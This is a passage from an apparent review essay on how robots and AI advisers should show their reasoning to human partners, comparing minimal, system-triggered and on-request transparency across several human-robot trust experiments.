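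Kox and colleagues want calibrated trust rather than the highest possible trust, and they regard a loss of trust after an error as healthy. They are concerned about a robot that changes course for a good reason but loses its partner's trust because it says nothing. The partner may then take over and lose the benefit of the robot's ability to adapt. In the successful missions, the silent robot lost trust for making the right decision, and an explanation prevented that loss. When the mission failed, people lowered their ratings just as much with the explanation as without it, so the explanation did not make them ignore the evidence.

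They also point out that participants had to follow the robot and could not question it. They suggest that in practice a robot could ask permission before doing something unplanned, or its partner could decide beforehand when it may act alone. A partner who can ask for more detail might also learn enough to refuse a bad detour.

This answer shows that an explanation can prevent an undeserved loss of trust, but not that people can tell a sound explanation from an unsound one. The participants whose robot was wrong lowered their trust only after the mission had failed. To catch the mistake at the turn, they would have needed information that differed between the good detour and the bad one, such as the age of the river reading or the chance that the ground would not hold. Adding uncertainty statements of this kind raised correct rejections from 67 to 81 per cent in the experiment by Mercado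 and colleagues.

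## The case for showing only what is needed

Students caught more bad plans with Mercado and colleagues' fullest display when comparing two plans at a computer. The soldier following the scouting robot, however, is walking over rough ground and watching a treeline. Anything on the robot's display competes with those tasks for the soldier's attention, so the case for a minimal display starts with how little the soldier can read while doing them.

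Most of what the robot could report doesn't affect the soldier's next decision. When the robot turns into the gully, its computer holds motor temperatures, wheel speeds, an estimate of its own position and perhaps 40 possible routes with a score for each. The soldier only has to decide whether to let it continue or call it back, and it helps to know where the robot is heading and why it left the planned route. A motor temperature matters only if the motor is about to fail, and a soldier who receives every figure has to find the one or two that matter. Some people seem to cope by ignoring the extra information, as most people with the fullest display did in the experiment by Boyce and colleagues.

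Some details would be useless even to a partner with time to read them. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) notes that deeper insight into how a system works, such as the results of probing its neural networks, is often too technical for users. It recommends concise explanations and a mix of speech and other signals to build justified trust without overwhelming the person.

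A full display can also look like proof that the robot is right. Suppose the robot has mistaken a shadow for a ditch. It can show the ditch on a map, estimate its depth, compare three ways around it and forecast a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time. All of these details depend on the same mistake, so they are no further evidence for a detour. A soldier with no time to trace them back to their source may still take them as several separate reasons to agree, which would strengthen automation bias. A display with only the new heading and the words "ditch ahead" gives the soldier one claim to check and less detail that might make the robot seem right.

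### A robot arm that shows its guess

*What Is My Robot Thinking?*, by Belsare, Karimi and colleagues at the University of Utah, tests how much a robot arm needs to show the person steering it. The arm has seven joints, which would be hard to control one by one with a game controller, so the person and the robot share the work. The robot uses the person's joystick movements and a camera on the arm to guess which object the person wants, and then helps to move the arm towards it. A simple formula blends the two commands:

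u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the movement the person asks for, u_r is the movement the robot computes for its guessed goal, and u is the movement the arm makes. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence in its guess.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the robot guesses wrong. The person wants a cup on the left and steers towards it at 10 centimetres a second. The robot guesses that the target is a bottle on the right and computes a movement towards it at the same speed. If α is 0.2, the arm moves left at 6 centimetres a second. At 0.5 the two commands cancel and the arm stops. At 0.6 it moves right at 2 centimetres a second, away from the cup. The person can see that the arm isn't following their command, but can't tell whether the robot has guessed the wrong object or the controller is faulty.

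The robot's guess comes from a belief distribution, which gives its confidence in each possible goal, for example 60 per cent for the bottle, 30 per cent for the cup and 10 per cent for a can. A sparse display shows only the leading guess, the bottle, while a rich display also shows the alternatives and the numbers. Belsare and colleagues define goal legibility as how clearly the person can identify the robot's current predicted goal. They use "legibility" to describe the display, whereas other researchers had used it for movements that let an onlooker work out where a robot is going. A single box around the bottle makes the goal legible, so the experiment could test whether showing the rest of the distribution adds anything.

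The 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, used the arm for two tasks. In shelving, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In sorting, they had to find a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can among six cluttered objects and put them in the right recycling bins in a set order. Everyone tried six conditions in each task and then chose a favourite. The five conditions with assistance all used the same software to infer the goal and blend the commands.

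| Condition | What the person saw or heard | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | No assistance and no feedback | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | Nothing about the robot's guess | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the likeliest object | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes around all candidates, with names and confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
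| Sparse speech | The name of the object when the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich speech | Names and confidence scores of the leading candidates | 0% | 8% |

All four forms of feedback improved alignment, the share of the time in which the robot's guess matched the object the person was meant to be handling. This held in both tasks, and the four forms did not differ significantly. Feedback could improve the guesses without any change to the software because the guesses depend on how the person moves the joystick, and someone who sees a box around the wrong object can steer more decisively towards the right one. The robot also switched between guesses less often when people had feedback, which Belsare and colleagues take as a sign that people had less correcting to do.

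Showing the full belief distribution therefore brought no measurable gain in coordination over showing only the leading guess. With only 25 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it was large enough to detect the benefit of showing something rather than nothing.

Only the sparse visual display raised trust significantly, and only in the cluttered sorting task, where trust averaged 5.52 out of 7, compared with 4.56 for assistance without feedback. In shelving, the same display raised average trust from 4.40 to 5.28. This gain of 0.88 points was close to the 0.96 in sorting but was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results are only weak evidence that the display's effect differed between the tasks.

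Preferences changed much more between the tasks. For shelving, 13 people chose the rich visual display and six the sparse one. For sorting, 12 chose the sparse display and only four the rich one. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving because they helped explain the robot's thinking, but while sorting "did not even look at the labels or the numbers". Belsare and colleagues suggest that the rich display strengthened trust in shelving, the simpler task. Most people preferred it there, but trust ratings did not rise significantly with it, and they rose more with the sparse display.

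Rich speech was the least successful form of feedback. The robot would announce, "I am 60 percent confident you want to grasp the bottle", then give its confidence in the cup, and the announcements changed whenever its guess did. Participants had to listen at the robot's pace while steering an arm, whereas they could glance at a screen when it suited them. One found the speech "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". The researchers had already shortened it after a pilot study by leaving out any object with a confidence of 40 percent or less. Since the confidences add up to 100 percent, the robot should never have named more than two objects at once, but even that was too much for most people to listen to while they worked. Some liked the sparse speech, because hearing a single name let them keep their eyes on the objects instead of the tablet.

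Both visual displays stayed on the screen throughout the task and differed in how much information they showed. Comparing them therefore gives no reason to prefer occasional messages to a constant display.

The experiment also favoured showing very little, because the participants always knew which object was the right one. The robot was guessing their own intention, so the name of the object it had guessed was enough to reveal a mistake. The soldier, however, doesn't know whether the gully is a better route than the road. A display that shows only "heading through gully" makes the robot's goal clear but gives the soldier no way to tell whether it is a good one.

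### Some reasoning helps, and more can hurt

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied people who had to make that kind of judgment. Their participants supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. RoboLeader, the Army Research Laboratory's convoy-planning agent, suggested leaving the planned route at six points on each of three half-hour missions. Six of the 18 suggestions were wrong.

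Participants could work out which of RoboLeader's suggestions to reject. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and a commander sent messages confirming a danger or reporting that it had passed. If it had passed, the participant should reject RoboLeader's suggestion and keep the convoy on its route. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions, while ignoring messages meant for other units. Once they acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused while they decided, so they were busy but had no time pressure when choosing a route.

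In the first experiment, three groups of 20 people received different messages:

- The notice group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route.
- The reason group also learned why, for example "due to Potential IED", meaning an improvised explosive device.
- The reason-and-age group also saw how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as "TOR: 1" for a time of report one hour earlier.

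All three groups got these messages only when RoboLeader suggested a detour. In this report's terms, all three displays were contextual, but they differed in how much detail they gave.

The second experiment used another 60 people and the same three levels, but gave participants more information about their surroundings. The table shows the average results for both experiments. The errors and correct decisions in the first experiment do not add up to exactly 18 because the published figures are slightly inconsistent.

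| Experiment and group | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, notice | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 7.6 s |
| First, reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 7.5 s |
| First, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 8.1 s |
| Second, notice | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 10.9 s |
| Second, reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 12.5 s |
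| Second, reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 12.5 s |

In the first experiment, people who received only a notice accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, about as many as if they had chosen at random. Adding the reason cut wrong acceptances by almost two thirds, but also adding the age of the information reversed most of that reduction. Both changes were statistically significant. Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions were in the notice-only group.

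The groups differed less across all 18 decisions, because people in every group accepted nearly all the right suggestions. The reason group made 1.6 more correct decisions than the notice group, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.053). People made one fewer correct decision when RoboLeader added the age, but that difference was not significant. The extra information therefore clearly did harm only where RoboLeader was wrong, although those are the cases in which a convoy most needs a human supervisor.

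The reason gave people only information they could have found on the map, where an icon already marked the possible bomb. It may have helped by showing them which icon the suggestion was based on, and so which of the commander's messages to compare it with. If so, a few words were valuable because they directed people to a check they could make.

Response times are harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues treat a quick decision as a possible sign of complacency, because the person may have thought about it less. Average decision times did not differ significantly between the groups. But when people in the reason group accepted a wrong suggestion, they took only 6.1 seconds on average, compared with about 8 seconds in the other two groups. By that measure, the reason group was the most complacent when it made mistakes, even though it made the fewest. Only 11 people in the group accepted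 any wrong suggestions, so the average may not represent the group as a whole.

The reason group, which used RoboLeader best, also gave it the lowest ratings. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, the average was 54.4 in the reason group, 58.6 in the notice group and 61.6 in the reason-and-age group, although only the difference between the reason group and the reason-and-age group was significant. The reason group also found RoboLeader less usable than the other two groups did. Wright and colleagues think that seeing the reason made people more critical of the suggestions, which lowered their ratings and improved their decisions.

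### When people knew more about the detour

In the first experiment, participants knew only that the suggested detour was at least as safe as the original route. In the second, the map also marked possible dangers along the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were therefore longer, listing the dangers on both routes and weighting each as high, medium or low, as in "Potential IED (H), Potential Sniper (M), Dense Fog (L)". The fullest messages also gave the age of each item.

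This time RoboLeader's reasoning made little difference to the decisions, and all three groups made about 13 correct ones. The reason-and-age group again accepted the most wrong suggestions, but the differences between groups were not significant.

There is a bigger difference between the two experiments. With only a notice, people in the second experiment, who knew more about the surroundings, were more reluctant to accept any suggestion, right or wrong. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people in the first (1.00 instead of 3.25), but they also rejected more right ones (3.75 instead of 0.85) and made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. The drop in wrong suggestions accepted is therefore not enough alone to show that knowing more about the surroundings cured complacency.

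Wright and colleagues suspect that the design of the experiment encouraged this. Participants saw one piece of information about the planned route and two about the detour, which gave them more reasons to reject the detour. The messages also differed between the experiments, as the maps did, because only the second experiment included the weights. The researchers therefore warn against treating the comparison as a clean test of how much people should know about their surroundings. Still, a stated reason plausibly helps most when the person has little other information, as in the first experiment.

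### Overload or undue deference

Overload may explain why one more piece of information would make people accept bad advice. When people have too much to take in, they may stop weighing it properly. Wright and colleagues expected this before they ran the experiments, predicting that performance would improve with some reasoning and fall again with more, much as it improves with moderate stress and falls when stress becomes severe.

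In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used eye movements to study why people behaved as they did when they had limited information about their surroundings. They concluded that people without access to the agent's reasoning were probably complacent. Those with the most information were more likely to be overwhelmed by its amount or type, and had difficulty using it to make decisions.

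The other explanation is that participants deferred too much to RoboLeader. They knew what the time of report meant, but nobody had told them how to use it. A bomb reported four hours ago might be gone, or it might still be there. Someone who can't tell what the time implies may assume that RoboLeader has already allowed for it and accept the suggestion. Wright and colleagues put more weight on this ambiguity in their longer report.

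Deference seems to explain the first experiment better than overload does. The fullest message was only one figure longer than the one that had worked well. People who received it spotted as many threats on the camera feeds as the other groups, and answered questions about their surroundings better than the reason group did. They also reported less time pressure and frustration, although neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Overloaded people would probably have struggled with their other tasks too. These participants may instead have left more of the route decision to RoboLeader and focused on those other tasks.

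Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where the fullest message listed several dangers, each with a weight and an age. People who received it spotted an average of about 40 threats, against 48 in the reason group, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052). But the fullest message did not significantly increase wrong acceptances in that experiment, so the clearest sign of overload and the clearest rise in bad decisions come from different experiments.

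A designer would respond differently to each problem. If people are overloaded, the robot should leave out the report's age. If they don't know what to make of the age, the robot could spell out the implication, for example "Report four hours old. Check with command before leaving route." An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing all participants the age but giving only half of them a rule for using it. If the rule restored good decisions, the problem was interpreting the age, not the amount of information.

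The results of Mercado and colleagues also suggest that the number of items is not the only thing that matters. Their fullest display showed more than RoboLeader's longest message in the first experiment, and people rejected bad plans more often with it. Its statements of uncertainty, such as the one about fog, bore directly on the choice between two plans. When a message gives only the time of a report, the person has to work out why that time matters.

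### How little is too little

Someone who favors fuller information can accept these results and still reject a robot that tells people nothing. The robot arm's guesses matched people's intentions least well when it gave no feedback, and people in the first RoboLeader experiment accepted the most bad advice when RoboLeader gave no reason for it. Both studies therefore support showing only a little information rather than none.

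A robot that refuses a request without explaining why can also take longer to regain its partner's trust. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot did. This result is about trust, so it doesn't show that the explanations made people better at judging when the robot should have refused.

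People can notice when an explanation leaves too much out. In the guide-dog experiment by Young and colleagues, participants rated the robot's brief phrases as more complete when they included the planned route, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A message can therefore include more of what a person needs and still be short.

The minimum depends on what the person has to decide and what they already know. Someone steering the robot arm needs the name of the object it has guessed. Someone supervising RoboLeader needs to know which danger prompted the suggested detour. RoboLeader's bare notice, the shortest message in the experiment, was too short to be a good minimal display because people could not easily tell what to check.

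The minimal policy is difficult to apply because the designer has to predict what the partner will need. If the designer of the scouting robot leaves radio range off the display because it rarely matters, the soldier who knows about the relay drone won't realise that a long detour to stay in range is unnecessary. A full display would show the reason for the detour, although the soldier might not find it among 30 other figures.

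A fixed minimum may not suit even the same person for long. Within a session of about 75 minutes, the people using the robot arm mostly preferred rich information for shelving and sparse information for sorting. Belsare and colleagues conclude that a display should change during use, and propose varying its richness with the robot's uncertainty, the task's complexity and the person's behaviour.

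## The case for letting the system decide when to inform

A display that changes during use needs a rule for when to change, and with adaptive transparency the system applies that rule. The robot shows little while its partner relies on it sensibly, and more when the partner's trust no longer seems to match what the robot can do.

The main argument for letting the robot decide when to inform is that it demands less of the soldier's attention. A permanent display is useful only to a soldier who keeps looking at it. If the soldier looks every 20 seconds for two seconds, the display takes up six minutes of every hour, mostly to confirm that nothing has changed. Four messages an hour, each read in five seconds, would take up 20 seconds. If the robot sends them only when the soldier is about to rely on it wrongly, they take the soldier's attention only when they could change a decision.

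This trigger is narrower than an event such as a blocked road, because a message about misplaced trust also depends on the partner. A fallen tree would set off the same message for everyone, but a soldier who already checks every woodland detour doesn't need a warning about woodland, while one who accepts them all does.

A permanent display may also lose its effect. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, point out that people sometimes pay less attention to information that is always there, and that a robot that keeps talking can be annoying. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, note that misplaced trust can sustain itself. A soldier who never lets the robot choose the route never sees it choose well, and so may need an outside prompt to start relying on it.

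### How a system can detect misplaced trust

Okamura and Yamada's method uses four probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the robot will do the task successfully.
- P_man is the chance that the human will do it successfully by hand.
- P_trust is the human's estimate of P_auto.
- P̂_man is the human's estimate of P_man, or self-confidence.

The obvious definition of over-trust is that P_trust is higher than P_auto. But the system can't read P_trust from the human's mind, so Okamura and Yamada use conditions that it can check:

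Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

In over-trust, the human thinks the robot is better at the task when the human is actually better. In under-trust, the human thinks they are better when the robot is. The system infers what the human thinks from their behaviour, since a human who leaves the task to the robot presumably thinks it will do better. To determine which is actually better, the system needs estimates of both success rates. Okamura and Yamada suggest calculating the robot's from its sensors and algorithms, and the human's from the difficulty of the task or from practice runs. When the system detects over-trust or under-trust, it sends a cue and keeps monitoring what the human does.

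Suppose the scouting robot has a 0.5 chance of choosing a good route and the soldier has a 0.7 chance. The soldier judges their own chance correctly but believes the robot's is 0.9, so they let the robot choose. This is a mistake, because over 20 choices the robot would find about 10 good routes and the soldier about 14. The system can detect the mistake without knowing the figure of 0.9, because it sees the soldier leave the choice to the robot. If a warning lowers the soldier's belief about the robot to 0.6, the soldier will take over, even though that belief is still too high.

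The conditions therefore test who should do the task more than they test trust. A soldier might rate the robot correctly at 0.5 but put their own chance at only 0.4. This soldier would also leave the choice to the robot, which the system would classify as over-trust. The actual error is too little self-confidence, and the soldier would learn nothing new from a warning about the robot.

A busy soldier may also have a good reason to rely on a robot that is worse than the soldier at choosing routes. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying P_man by a factor, γ, which is less than 1 when the human would rather continue with something else. If watching the treeline makes γ 0.6, the soldier's P_man falls from 0.7 to 0.42, which is below the robot's 0.5, so the system sends no warning.

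### A warning during a thunderstorm

Okamura and Yamada tested the over-trust half of their method with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at the road image themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50 per cent. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

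One group had only this constant indicator. The other four groups also got a warning when they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had already done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a written message, "This choice might not be a good idea." It came just after the participant pressed the button, so it was mostly useful for later choices.

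The table shows the results for the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. Another 78 strayed too far from the route to finish in time. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the human and the drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them. A score of zero means they did no better than chance.

| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Sensitivity in storm | Correct in storm |
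|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

The group without warnings hardly changed its behaviour, although the sky had darkened, thunder was audible and the indicator had dropped. All four groups with warnings inspected significantly more roads by hand in the storm than before it. Only the written message improved sensitivity significantly compared with no warning. The differences in the share of correct inspections were not significant.

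The method seems to have worked simply by moving inspections from the drone to the human. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86 per cent of the time. If they do 63 per cent of the inspections and a drone that is right half the time does the rest, about 73 per cent of all inspections should be correct. This is close to the 72 per cent in the table.

This is good evidence that people can ignore a constant display when it matters. Okamura and Yamada think participants saw the indicator fall but didn't work out what it meant for their next choice, and might have done so in a longer experiment. They acknowledge that earlier studies found continuous information effective.

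The evidence that timing made the difference is weaker. All four warnings followed the same rule about when to appear, yet the written warning had a much larger effect on behaviour than the cartoon. The written warning was also the only one that referred to the participant's choice. It called that choice a bad idea, which amounted to recommending the other because the screen had two buttons. No group saw the written warning at random moments or all the time.

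The storm also never cleared, so inspecting by hand remained the better choice once it began. A message that merely discouraged people from using automation would have worked just as well. The experimenters controlled the drone's accuracy, so they could set the system to warn people at the right time. A real drone would have to detect when a warning was needed.

### Predicting whether a message will help

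Okamura and Yamada's system waits for someone to make the wrong choice at least twice. Fukuchi and Yamada wanted to act before the first mistake. Their Predictive Reliance Calibrator predicts how likely the human is to give the next task to the AI, both with a cue and without one, and compares each prediction with the AI's chance of success:

gap without cue = |r_without − p|

gap with cue = |r_with − p|

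Here r is the predicted chance that the human will rely on the AI, and p is the AI's chance of success. The system shows the cue if it would shrink the gap between r and p by more than a set threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer cues.

In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85.4 per cent chance of success. The model predicted a 34.9 per cent chance that the participant would rely on the AI without a cue, and a 65.7 per cent chance with one. The cue would therefore cut the gap between the AI's chance of success and the participant's predicted reliance from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7. The system showed the cue, and the participant rightly chose the AI.

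The task was to read distorted characters in 60 images, and the cue was the AI's confidence in its answer. The AI was right about half the time overall, but did better on the kinds of image used in its training. Fukuchi and Yamada first collected choices from 151 people who saw cues on a random selection of the images, from none to all of them. They trained a model on this data, and it predicted people's choices correctly about 82 per cent of the time. Then they let the calibrator choose the cues for another 52 people.

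People's choices got worse with fewer cues when the cues came at random, but the number of cues made little difference when the calibrator chose the moments. This is more direct evidence about timing than the drone experiment, because both conditions used the same kind of cue. However, the comparison was not fully randomised, because the people with random cues had taken part earlier and their data had been used to train the model.

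Fewer cues may have been enough because people learned which kinds of image the AI handled well. Of the 45 who left comments, 21 said they had looked for features such as a blue background when deciding. One participant saw a confidence of 0.89 on the first image and nothing on the next three, which were similar. The participant gave all four to the AI, and it got them right. The system then showed confidences of 0.09 and 0.21 on two unfamiliar kinds of image, and the participant did both by hand.

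Another participant also saw no cue on the first four images, but the AI would have got all four wrong. The experimenters had set a high threshold to limit cues to about 20 per cent of the images. After relying on the AI three times and seeing it fail each time, the participant did the fourth and fifth images by hand, though the AI would have got the fifth one right. The model had predicted a 95.6 per cent chance that the participant would choose the AI for that image, perhaps because it had a blue background. Neither participant could tell whether a cue was missing because the AI was likely to succeed and no cue was needed, as in the first case, or only because the threshold was high, as in the second.

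The calibrator's target is also questionable. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that it ignores the human's own ability, and people who read the characters themselves were right 84 per cent of the time. Suppose the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 similar images. The calibrator would aim for people to rely on the AI for 60 images and read the other 40 themselves, which would give about 70 correct answers. People who read all 100 themselves would get 84. Okamura and Yamada avoid this error because they compare the human with the machine in their conditions.

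### Changing how much to show

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) varied how much information came with each message, rather than whether a message appeared. They also took workload into account. Their participants searched buildings with a simulated scouting robot, which went in first and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy. Anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds to injury. Gunmen were present half the time, and the robot was right 70 per cent of the time.

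With low transparency, participants saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

Whether the extra information is worth having depends on how much time a mistake would waste. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen. Following the advice takes nine seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while heavy armour always takes seven. Someone who knew the robot's accuracy but had only its recommendation should therefore choose heavy armour. The thermal images can make light armour worthwhile by letting that person check the recommendation.

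Akash and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions step by step when the things that matter are partly hidden. It has four main parts:

| Part of the model | In the building search |
|---|---|
| State | The person's trust and workload, each low or high |
| Action | The robot's recommendation, whether its last one was right, and the level of transparency |
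| Observation | Whether the person agrees, and how long they take to respond |
| Reward | Minus the seconds lost through the choice of armour, and minus the seconds spent deciding |

The system controls only one part of the action, the level of transparency. After each response it updates its estimate of the person's trust and workload, then picks the level with the highest expected reward from that point on. The reward combines the two time costs:

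R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

R_T is the reward for good choices of armour, and R_W is the reward for quick responses. The weight ζ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more importance to good choices.

The model's probabilities came from data on 196 people. High transparency was usually the most likely to move someone from high trust to low. Akash and colleagues attribute this to people spotting the robot's mistakes. High transparency was also the most likely to keep workload high. Medium transparency was better than low transparency at reducing workload, perhaps because people with too little information struggled to decide.

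With the weight ζ at 0.50, the system never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when the person's trust was very likely to be high.

Akash and colleagues then tested these policies on another 197 people. People chose their armour best with fixed high transparency, when they always saw the thermal images, and responded faster with fixed low transparency, when they never saw them. The adaptive policies fell between the two on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, people chose better than with fixed medium transparency but took longer. Adapting let the designer trade accuracy against speed, but so does choosing a fixed level, and the results don't clearly show that adapting gives a better trade-off.

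The hidden states are also less informative than their names suggest, because "trust" is almost the same as agreement with the robot. In the fitted model, a person with high trust agrees with the robot 98 per cent of the time, and one with low trust disagrees more than 99 per cent of the time. Someone who studies the thermal images and concludes that the robot is right counts as highly trusting, and the time they spent on the images counts as high workload.

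### Asking for help at the right time

Adaptive methods depend on how well the machine estimates its own ability. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested how much that estimate matters, using software that classified pictures of animals and vehicles. Two versions each labelled 80 per cent of the images correctly. One based its confidence on the probability it had assigned to its chosen label, which is often too high when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

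Before each of 50 images, the software reported whether it needed help. The person had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label. The software then showed its own label and its confidence, and the person rated their trust so far.

In the first round, with eight participants, average trust was about 34 per cent higher with the trained self-assessment. Participants also relied on the software more sensibly:

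| Average per session | Basic confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Correct team answers | 90% | 95% |

Of the about ten errors the software would have made in 50 images, people caught roughly half with the basic version and three quarters with the trained one. In this case, higher trust went with better decisions. A second round with eight other people had similar results, and trust rose by about 52 per cent.

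Both versions gave a message on every image, so the experiment shows the value of accurate self-assessment but doesn't test the value of giving messages only when necessary. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the laboratory that ran the study, and all had experience with AI. People who know that software can report high confidence and still be wrong may make better use of a request for help than others would.

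In the first round, the software asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, which began at 50 per cent. The threshold dropped by five points if someone ignored a request and rose by five if someone stepped in unasked. Oddly, this meant that a person who trusted the software too much and ignored its requests would get fewer of them. The rule adapts the machine to the person's habits, whether or not those habits are sound, although Warmsley and colleagues describe it as calibrating trust.

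### Feedback that told people to check

A cue triggered by misplaced trust does not always improve decisions. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed missions for uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Everyone used both a low-transparency and a high-transparency display. In half the conditions, participants whose trust was inappropriate also received a feedback message to take their time and check the display carefully.

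The feedback, which told people to look more carefully at the displayed information, did not make their use of the advice more accurate or add to the benefit of the fuller display. Higher transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions and reduced perceived workload, so the displays did contain useful information.

One likely reason is that general doubt doesn't help people find a particular mistake. During the thunderstorm, people could do better by inspecting every road manually, but no such blanket rule helps when the adviser is usually right. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), a study of displays that people could expand themselves, describes a vehicle task from the same laboratory in which the adviser was right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted all its advice over 100 missions would make 80 correct decisions. If a warning led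 them to reject 20 recommendations at random, they would reject about 16 good ones and four bad ones, and make about 68 correct decisions.

Knowing what to check is also hard. In Tatasciore and colleagues' task, people chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. When the adviser was wrong, it had left out a factor such as rain on one vehicle's path, or got its effect wrong. On the fuller display, the only sign of this might be a symbol missing from a bar chart, or a wrong number beside it. The adviser also made small errors in a tenth of the missions where its recommendation was right, so a careful person could find a real error and reject good advice.

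The system's estimate of a person's trust is another possible weak point. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but their trust did not differ between the two groups. A system that inferred their trust from their behaviour would have misjudged it. Behaviour is sometimes a better guide. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) describes a model of people's decisions to rely on a search assistant, and the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability closely matched people's own ratings.

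If the system estimates trust poorly, it will send the message to the wrong people or at the wrong time. Such errors matter more for feedback meant to correct an attitude than for Okamura and Yamada's warning, which corrects a choice regardless of why the person made it. But even with a perfect estimate, participants would not have learned which symbol was missing, so the message's vagueness seems the more likely problem.

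An experiment could test this by keeping the trigger the same and changing only the words. One group would read "Check the display carefully", and another would read "No rain data for this route. Check the map." If only the second message improved decisions, the wording would be at fault. A third group could get the second message at random moments, to show whether the trigger helped. Recording how long people looked at the map would show whether they ignored the advice to check or followed it and found nothing.

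The adviser can send the more specific message because it can detect that it has no rain data. It could not warn that it had overlooked the rain, because if it could detect that mistake, it could also correct it. Similarly, a scouting robot that has misread the ground might estimate its own chance of choosing well at 0.9 and the soldier's at 0.7, see the soldier accept the detour, and send nothing. The soldier would then have to decide to ask for more information. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially when a complex system meets a new situation.

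## The case for letting the person choose how much to see

With adaptable transparency, the person decides how much the robot shows. The scouting robot's display stays brief until the soldier opens a fuller version. This display is contextual, but the soldier's request triggers the extra detail, so it doesn't depend on the robot detecting a problem.

The soldier often knows things the robot doesn't, for example that the gully floods after rain. The soldier also knows how confident they feel, which Okamura and Yamada's system had to infer from which button people pressed.

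People may also pay more attention to information they have asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues base this argument on theories of attention, which hold that people look for information they expect to be useful and process it more deeply. Someone who opens a display has presumably decided it is worth reading, but people can ignore a permanent one, as many did with the reliability indicator during the thunderstorm.

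An early study, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), used a simulation with several vehicles to compare information on request with an explanation that people had to step through in a fixed order. People trusted the system more when they could request information, and performed as well or sometimes better. They asked for the fuller information on 68 per cent of trials and decided faster, according to Tatasciore and colleagues. However, stepping through every part of an explanation is slow, so the experiment shows that people should be able to skip parts, but not that a request button is better than having everything on the screen at once.

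### Information on request against a fixed display

Tatasciore and colleagues made that second comparison in two experiments with their vehicle task and its imperfect adviser. The brief display showed how much weight the adviser gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor, with bar charts showing how it reached that result. Each participant completed 50 missions with the brief display, 50 with the fuller one and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

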